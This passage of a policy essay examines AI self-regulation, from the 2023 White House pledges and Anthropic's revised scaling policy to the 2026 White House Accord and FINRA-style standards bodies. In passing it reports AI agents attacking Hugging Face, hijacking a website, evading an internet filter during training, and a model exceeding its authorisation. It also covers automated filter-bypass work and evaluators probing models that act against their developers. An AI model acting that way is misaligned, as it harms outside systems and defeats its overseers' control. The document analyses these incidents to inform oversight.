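In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Nine more joined over the next year. They promised, among other things, to have both staff and outsiders test models before release, to share information about risks and to protect model weights from theft. The Biden administration set no penalties for breaking the commitments and assigned no agency to check compliance.

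*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that after Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would stand by the pledges. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Some signs, such as progress reports from Google and Salesforce, suggested that the pledges had encouraged openness, but FedScoop could not establish that the companies had done the work because of them. A company that already tested its models could keep a promise to test them without changing anything.

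*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, 2025) scored the 16 signatories' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 scored zero.

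The study used only public evidence, so a company with excellent security would score zero if it said nothing about it, and one with good documents could do well despite poor practices. Companies also have a better excuse for saying little about security than about any other subject. The scores therefore measure how far an outsider could confirm that a company had kept its word, not whether it had. A year after OpenAI came top, its agents attacked Hugging Face, and its pledge to test models before release did not cover the internal model mainly responsible.

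In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries made more specific promises. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds, but companies chose their own thresholds and could keep this promise by setting them high. Several companies published frameworks in time, though xAI produced only a draft.

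Nobody had the authority to settle disputes about these promises either, as a court could have if they had been law. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public weeks before it published a document on the model's safety. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

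Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on those of biological laboratories, and required stronger safeguards against theft and misuse as models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind.

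This was a better promise than most, because it specified a condition and what the company would do if it arose. Anthropic also acted on it. In May 2025 it applied the third level's safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that Anthropic had narrowed the security requirement shortly before it would have had to meet it. The safeguards no longer had to stop employees from stealing the model's weights if they already had access to the systems that processed them. The original requirement may have been unrealistic, because protecting weights from such people is very difficult.

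On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to pause training. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety. The new version allows more flexible responses. It also commits Anthropic to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

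Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Mint's *Guardrails off for Anthropic*, the company also blamed the political climate, in which safety had gained little traction at the federal level. Mint notes that the announcement came a day after the US defence secretary gave Anthropic a deadline to relax other safeguards, but a source familiar with the matter said the two were unrelated.

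Uncertainty about the science was another reason. Mowshowitz's critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarises Anthropic's own review of what the policy had achieved. Anthropic had hoped that clear thresholds would produce agreement about how dangerous each model was, but they had not, especially in biology. A rule requiring a company to stop at a threshold is hard to apply when its own scientists cannot say whether a model has crossed it.

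Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. He still thinks it broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other in future. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the commitments and argued internally for the change, maintains that the specific commitments were a mistake in the first place. Anthropic could also point out that in version 2 of the policy it had reserved the right to lower some requirements if a rival pressed ahead without comparable safeguards.

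Neither account gives step 5 much support. If Anthropic is right, a company acting alone cannot realistically keep a promise of this kind, even if it means to. If its critics are right, Anthropic could have kept the promise and chose not to. Either way, a government that had relied on the policy in 2023 would have lost its main protection two and a half years later, without a vote or a public consultation.

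But Anthropic says the policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and California and New York then required such frameworks by law. The companies had in effect tested a rule before legislators adopted it, which is a good use of self-regulation but is different from using it to replace the law.

The commitments in version 3.0 have a short record so far. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated method of getting past its biological-weapons filters that worked at least as well as the hundreds of people it rewards for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic made the comparison itself. Outsiders were more involved in assessing its first risk report. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had access to a draft of Anthropic's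 internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report.

### Why a lone promise is expensive

OpenAI has faced the same pressure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, whereas one tester of GPT-4 had been given six months. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. That is plausible, since software can run in an hour tests that once took a team weeks. But the same tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI's own rules set no minimum testing period, so an outsider could not tell whether it had cut testing time too much.

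In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would say so publicly. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, explains why companies want such clauses. A company that spends more on safety releases its models later and loses customers. It may then lose the investors who would have paid for the computing power to train its next model.

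Arithmetic also shows why one company's pause may achieve little. Suppose a company is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival in reaching a dangerous capability and pauses for *P* months while the rival carries on. The pause delays the capability's arrival by *L* or *P* months, whichever is smaller. With a lead of 3 months and a pause of 12, the delay is 3 months, and the company ends up 9 months behind its rival. If both companies paused for 12 months, the delay would be 12 months and neither would lose its position.

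This reasoning applies to dangers that arise as soon as anybody has the capability, such as a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. It doesn't excuse carelessness in a company's own operations. If OpenAI had stopped its evaluation in June, its agents would not have attacked Hugging Face in July, however fast its rivals were moving. Yet companies can cite competition as a reason for neglecting either kind of danger. They also estimate their own leads, and a company that needs to pause only when it has a large lead has an incentive to underestimate that lead.

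A joint promise to slow down would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down alone, but competitors who make one may be breaking competition law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. Companies that can't keep such promises alone or safely make them together need some help from the law.

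### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless held back models or training without an order from any regulator. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September, after an agent got round an internet filter during a training run that month.

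At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further on 30 November and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

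These decisions are evidence that a commercial developer will sometimes give up revenue for safety. Pausing part of its training for two weeks is expensive for a company in a close race, and cancelling a release is even more expensive.

But most of the pauses came after the companies' agents had already broken into other people's systems or escaped a control. These pauses show that managers will respond to an accident, as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island. They are much weaker evidence that managers will act on a warning alone, like the one OpenAI had in June.

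The pauses also don't show that companies keep their written rules. Anthropic paused some of its training about six months after it dropped the promise to pause. Supporters of version 3.0 can fairly say this vindicates flexible judgement, since the company stopped when it saw a reason to, without a formula. But flexible judgement also lets managers decide for themselves when to resume. OpenAI said in September that it would restart once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and it did not have to persuade anyone else.

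OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for self-regulation, because the company acted on its own tests before the model reached the public. It also had a commercial motive. Few businesses want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI's interests were close to the public's, as chemical companies' interests were in preventing explosions. A harder test of self-regulation would be a model that was dangerous because it did exactly what customers asked.

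Anthropic's November pause is difficult to assess because it concerns release, and a company can keep using an unreleased model internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary actions as steps towards principles he wants Congress to make law, rather than as a substitute for legislation.

The public also has to rely on companies to report the incidents that might justify a pause. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials reportedly knew for weeks before it became public. California sued the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No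 court has tested that claim, but if the number is even roughly right, OpenAI had disclosed only a small share of the incidents.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Earlier that month Trump had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", and Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. The companies promised four layers of checks:

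1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
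4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

The 2023 signatories promised particular kinds of safety work. The accord focuses on who checks the work, which partly addresses the complaint that outsiders could not verify the earlier pledges. It also covers training, where many of the summer's incidents occurred. But the National Law Review points out that it does not require companies to publish their auditors' reports, so anyone who tried to grade the accord as Wang and her colleagues graded the 2023 pledges could face the same lack of public information.

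Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force of its own, imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. National Law Review adds that it doesn't set auditor qualifications, a standard of independence or testing methods. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the gap a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited audits of this kind and would benefit from a stricter rule, but the question is a good one. The signatories say it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

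The second layer depends on employees who can tell their managers that something is wrong. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees about a week after the signing. One of them believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. An outsider cannot judge that claim. But Boeing's surveys showed what can happen when the people who check a company's work fear for their jobs, and nothing in the accord protects such employees.

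### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could enforce it

The argument that the accord is partly enforceable rests on the FTC's power to act against deceptive business practices. If a company tells the public that an independent auditor checks its models when none does, the FTC could sue it for misleading customers. The companies wrote that they were "committed to doing this" whether or not a law required it, which would make the statement harder to dismiss as a vague hope.

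There is a precedent in privacy. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking promises about its users' data, and Facebook settled by accepting an order that governed its future conduct. In 2019, eight years after the first complaint, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception and has to wait until the company breaches an order.

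The accord would be harder to enforce than a privacy promise. A company either shared a user's data or it did not, but it is less clear what counts as "robust" controls. The Cato Institute asks which agency or document would determine that, and without an answer a company with weak controls could claim to have kept its word. Deception law also protects people who may have relied on a false statement, while the victims of a rogue agent may never have been the developer's customers, and nobody misled them. The FTC can also act against practices that cause substantial injury, but it doesn't need the accord to do so.

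The FTC would also have to be willing to sue. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump set up in October to coordinate policy and keep the United States ahead in AI. Ferguson would have to take a company to court for breaking an agreement that Trump had signed and praised as self-policing.

Cato worries about the opposite danger. Since the accord does not say what sanctions the government may use, an administration that disliked a company could punish it severely with little justification, perhaps through export controls. Both worries arise because the accord does not define a breach or its consequences. Cato also sees a more modest benefit in the audit records, which would help a court decide whether a developer whose model caused harm had been reckless or unlucky. The promises would then carry some weight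 under ordinary negligence law, provided that an auditor had made the records.

### The December deadline and compliance so far

The accord gave no dates, so members of the Super Intelligence Force met the companies on 3 December to set some. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said the companies had agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They would have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and would "aim to" have a board committee meet by then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) confirms the December date for auditors and describes it as a deadline set by the Force.

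Neither account mentions a penalty for missing it. The order of the dates is also odd, because companies are to hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards the auditors would check. Those standards will be internal, so each company could still decide what it has to meet.

By early December Anthropic and OpenAI had taken public steps to comply. They were also the two companies that had promised outside scrutiny before the accord existed. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do not appear to have named an auditor, though they still had several weeks to do so.

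Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that METR had begun work on those terms and connected the step to the accord. OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. Their terms differ a good deal:

| Evaluator and company | The work | The main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
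| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months testing whether models work against their developer's intentions | OpenAI can withhold material and chooses which staff they meet |
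| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR has the strongest position at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and that METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets, but Anthropic became more open during the talks. Because the evaluators got better terms by bargaining, a less respected evaluator might not have got them, and a company could offer worse terms next time.

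OpenAI's arrangements drew more criticism. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of organisations and its voluntary decision to invite them, but concludes that the pilot falls short of the pledge made by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot may well satisfy the accord. If so, the accord signed on 29 September required less of OpenAI than Altman had promised 17 days earlier.

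Even the narrower terms allow some independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain such limits as essential, and this right at least lets readers notice when OpenAI is suspiciously silent.

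Access may not be enough. Greenblatt wrote that the AI agents he used to analyse the Hugging Face records produced work that was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

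The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and Accenture's AI business will also evaluate Anthropic's models. That money could produce the skilled testers whom governments struggle to hire, but it could also create an industry that depends on the companies it assesses, as credit rating agencies do.

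Under the accord, an evaluator who finds a serious danger reports it to the board committee, but the accord has no requirements for how the committee must respond. OpenAI's committee may have little to discuss at first, because Apollo's four-month period will probably run into March 2027, well after the companies' January target for holding their first meetings.

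## Industry standards bodies under government supervision

Under the White House accord, each company chooses its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards. Supervised self-regulation would give both jobs to an industry-run self-regulatory organisation (SRO), which a public agency could overrule. The main proposals of 2026 copy FINRA, the SRO for American stockbrokers.

### How FINRA works

Brokers have to join FINRA if they want to trade securities in the United States. Thomas, who argues for bringing this arrangement to AI, contrasts them with companies that sell shares to the public, which can choose between the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq. Those exchanges are also SROs. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it.

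The SEC decides how FINRA must be governed, and currently requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. FINRA then writes the rules that brokers follow on matters such as record-keeping, money laundering and staff supervision. A minor rule change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it while the public comments. To rewrite a rule, FINRA must first take comments on a draft and get the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative, so it can fill a gap that the industry would prefer to leave.

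FINRA inspects and investigates its members and punishes them with fines, orders to repay customers, suspensions and permanent bars. A broker who disagrees can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Congress authorised brokers' associations of this kind in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor registered with the SEC the following year, but Congress did not make membership compulsory until 1983. Before then, a broker could stay outside and answer to the SEC directly. Most joined, partly because members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave each other.

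### FINRA's record

FINRA's predecessor, the industry's own regulator, also ran the Nasdaq market. In 1994 two economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers, who quoted shares in eighths of a dollar, almost never used the odd eighths for many leading shares. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again at unchanged quotes lost at least $250, twice what they would have lost with a gap of one eighth. The regulator had let this go on. According to Thomas, the SEC responded by requiring more varied boards, with some seats reserved for the public.

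The best-known failure involved Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, whose fraud came to light in December 2008. FINRA and its predecessor had regularly examined his brokerage, but he stole from clients of his separate investment-advice business, and FINRA maintained that it had no authority over investment advisers. The SEC did have that authority. Its inspector general later found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had never properly checked whether his trades took place. So the public supervisor also failed, with less excuse. FINRA afterwards set up an office for whistleblowers.

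An AI standards body could have a similar blind spot if its authority began only when a company released a model. It might examine released models carefully but have no right to ask about internal ones, such as the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

More recent complaints are that FINRA is too lenient. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it is supposed to protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but didn't use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, thought at least 13 brokerages deserved the label.

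Thomas replies that the SEC has compared SROs with other arrangements and consistently found that their expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh their weaknesses. The SEC has a stake in that finding, because it would have to do much of FINRA's work if FINRA disappeared. Still, critics of FINRA's leniency mostly want a stricter FINRA, and an agency with the SEC's powers could require one.

### Hassabis's proposal

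Hassabis published his proposal in July 2026, while he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. (He gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).) The standards body he proposed would first choose benchmarks and set a threshold score on each. A model that reached the thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer let others download it. Models from start-ups and universities would be exempt unless they reached the thresholds.

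Hassabis would at first only encourage a company with a frontier model to publish technical details, vet key staff, keep its systems secure and spend enough on safety research. The company would voluntarily share each new model with the body for up to 30 days before release. The body would test the model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and look for deception and attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would join tests that touched on national security. If a critical weakness emerged after release, the company would work with the body to fix it.

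The developers would pay most of the body's costs and help write its first tests, but the body would later write them alone. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

Hassabis's phrase "up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a company that handed over a model two days before its launch would comply. Kahn describes the proposal as asking for *at least* 30 days, which would be much stricter. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities came to light only after two months, so even a full month may be too short.

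Hassabis also doesn't say who would decide that the tests had proved effective, or by when. He expects them to become compulsory quickly, but brokers could stay out of FINRA's predecessor for more than 40 years. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research organisation, accepted the practical reasons for starting with voluntary reviews, but told Fortune that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

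### A body with a statute behind it

Thomas, a Harvard law student, had published a more detailed design in April. Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every company above a certain size to join an SRO. Congress could measure size by computing power, revenue or spending on AI research. The agency would then recognise the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry association, as the SRO. Every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to the Forum when Thomas wrote.

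Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approved. The companies would lend safety researchers to the committees that wrote the rules on audits, so the drafters would know how developers train and test models. This part of the design relies on step 1 of the argument, that developers know things regulators don't. But the agency would have the final say over rules and punishments.

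Thomas gives the example of a company whose new model scores above the Forum's threshold on a test of biological risk. The company must then run more safety tests and submit the results before deploying the model. If the results are inadequate, it has to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law. If the Forum did nothing, perhaps because its members did not want to punish a fellow member, the agency could ask a court to suspend the model, provided that Congress had given it the same enforcement powers as the SEC.

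Under the voluntary stage of Hassabis's proposal, the same company could have declined the review at the outset without risking a fine, and its rivals would then have had a reason to decline the next one. Thomas thinks compulsory membership would remove this pressure, because a careful company would no longer be at a disadvantage to a careless one. That is right for companies inside the system, but it would not cover a developer in China that did not sell in the United States.

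His example depends heavily on the threshold, which is one of the things the Forum could change most easily. Thomas would treat an updated benchmark as a minor change, which takes effect immediately while the agency considers whether to suspend it. If the agency had 60 days to decide, as the SEC does, a committee could relax the biological threshold on a Monday and a company could release its model that Friday. The agency might reverse the change a month later, but by then thousands of people could have used the model or, if its developer had published the weights, copied it. Congress could prevent this by letting the body tighten a threshold at once but requiring approval before it loosens one.

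### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

For a time the White House seemed likely to create a supervised body. In July it was considering a proposal, partly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, to put the new body under the SEC, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn describes. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them. But the SEC has no comparable experience of AI models and would have had to hire people who could recognise a bad safety test.

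On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the plan, reporting that the three companies now intended to create the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

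Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first asked for federal oversight, but the government declined for the moment to provide it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays The Information's explanation that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of the same story, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

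The authority would support outside testing of models before deployment, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Certification would fill a gap in the White House accord, which doesn't cover auditors' qualifications. 李 reports that the working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to do enough testing, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

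The people discussed for its leadership show how small the field is. They included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as a possible scientific adviser. Not everyone on the list had been approached. METR already evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI, so if Barnes took the post and kept her job at METR, she would have to stay out of any decision about certifying it.

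The authority is best treated as still at the planning stage. By early December 2026 no major news outlet appears to have reported its launch, and an aggregator's claim that it started in October remains unconfirmed. When administration officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December, the dates Reuters reported all concerned each company's own auditors, controls and board committee.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Thomas's design | Standards Authority, as reported |
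|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | Every broker | Nobody at first; later, frontier models must pass its tests to enter the US market | Every company above a size set by law | Undecided |
| Which public body can overrule it | The SEC | A federal overseer, not named | A new federal agency | None |
| Heaviest penalty | A permanent bar | None at first; later, exclusion from the US market | A bar on operating | Not announced |

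As reported, the authority would lack the public supervision that distinguishes FINRA from an ordinary trade association. Companies would be regulating themselves as a group, which has some advantages over each regulating itself alone, since rivals would at least have to meet the same standard. The chemical industry's programme also held its members to a common standard, but they reduced pollution more slowly than companies outside it.

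### A dozen members instead of three thousand

Thomas expects an AI standards body to have perhaps a dozen members, each with great political and cultural influence. He sees this as both a danger and an advantage. A supervising agency could watch 12 companies closely, whereas a fraudster like Madoff could hide among thousands.

A standards body with only a few members would depend heavily on each one's fees. FINRA's budget works out at about $430,000 per member, although large firms pay much more than small ones, and losing an average member would barely affect its income. If 12 AI developers shared equally the $84 million a year that IFP thinks a capable testing centre needs, each would pay $7 million, and the body would lose 8 per cent of its income if it expelled one of them. Congress could let the body raise the other members' fees to make up the loss, but those members would then pay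 more if they were strict enough to expel one.

A small membership also makes an independent board harder to assemble. If each of 12 companies has a seat, the board needs at least 13 independent directors to meet the SEC's condition for FINRA. They would have to understand frontier models without depending on a frontier developer for their income. Thomas also wants strong whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene, and both would matter more if the independent directors were weak.

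### The cartel charge and antitrust law

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs rules but, The Straits Times reports, questions who drafts them, who has a say and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that he wants the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry. He also praised Trump for opposing calls for self-regulation, two weeks before Trump signed an accord that he described as self-policing.

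Gomez runs a competitor, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the odd eighths on Nasdaq show that members of an SRO can serve themselves even under federal supervision. Thomas answers that rules would not keep newcomers out of frontier AI, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing and compliance costs little by comparison. This is a fair answer about cost, but it doesn't address rules that favor one way of doing business over another. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded. If the standards body required every developer to be able to suspend a model within a day, it would in effect ban open frontier models.

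Developers of open models have good reason to want a part in writing the standards. Under the reported plan, Meta and many open-model developers would not face evaluation in the first round, but the standards could apply to them later if their models reached the threshold. By then, other companies might have written the definition that covers them. Hassabis would give representatives of open-model developers seats on the board.

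The developers also face antitrust risk. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that September's lawsuit over their alleged coordination raises the possibility of harm to paying customers. The complaint alleges that the companies agreed to lower the quality of their products and improve them more slowly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #83*.

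A good motive may not protect developers who coordinate from antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on price competition among members before the US Supreme Court, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger. Developers who agreed to release models less often because racing is unsafe would be making a rather similar argument. Courts are usually more tolerant of common technical standards, whose benefits they weigh against any harm to competition. The legal risk is therefore higher for a coordinated slowdown, which Hassabis suggests his standards body might one day arrange, than for a shared test of hacking ability.

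FINRA faces less antitrust risk because Congress authorised it and the SEC supervises it, but that protection has limits. The New York Stock Exchange once made its members cut their telephone connections to a Texas dealer without explaining why. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against it, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. A Standards Authority with no public supervisor would be in a weaker position than the exchange was, because it would have no statutory backing.

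Amodei has said that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for safety discussions. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request to Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption, which would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration criticized the request. The accord says that its signatories will meet regularly to set standards, and the Center for AI Safety suggests that this sentence could turn out to be the most important in the document if it works as a waiver. But a voluntary accord can't repeal a statute, and private plaintiffs can sue even when the government chooses not to.

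Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. For example, the Justice Department can tell companies whether it would currently challenge a plan they propose. If the companies want only common tests and incident reports, they could use that procedure now. They need Congress mainly for an agreement about the pace of development, and Gomez is right that such an agreement deserves the most suspicion.

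### Public power in private hands

A body that Congress authorises faces a different legal problem, the private nondelegation doctrine, under which American courts limit how much governmental power Congress can give to private parties. In the leading case, from 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set binding hours and wages for the rest. The Court objected strongly to giving some companies power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs, which is close to what Gomez fears.

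FINRA has survived because it is subordinate to the SEC, and Thomas gives his supervising agency the final say for the same reason. Judges have recently become stricter about how much control the supervising agency must have. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against a private horse racing authority because its supervisor, the FTC, had too little power over the authority's rules. Congress quickly gave the FTC the power to rewrite them. Two years later another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision.

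A veto may therefore not give the supervising agency enough control over an AI SRO. The agency should also be able to write replacement rules, and it should review the most serious punishments before they take effect. That review could delay action against a dangerous model that is already on sale, so Congress could let the agency itself suspend a model in an emergency, based on the SRO's evidence.

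The first requirement matters more to the argument about expertise. An agency can rewrite a technical rule sensibly only if some of its own staff understand the subject, so American law pushes an SRO's designers towards giving government the competence that, according to step 2, it can't have. The agency would need less expertise with an SRO, because its staff would not have to draft every test themselves, but they would still need to know when a test was too easy.

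The unsupervised authority avoids this problem because Congress would not have given it any governmental power, but it would also have no way to make anyone obey.

### Whether a private body would delay a public one

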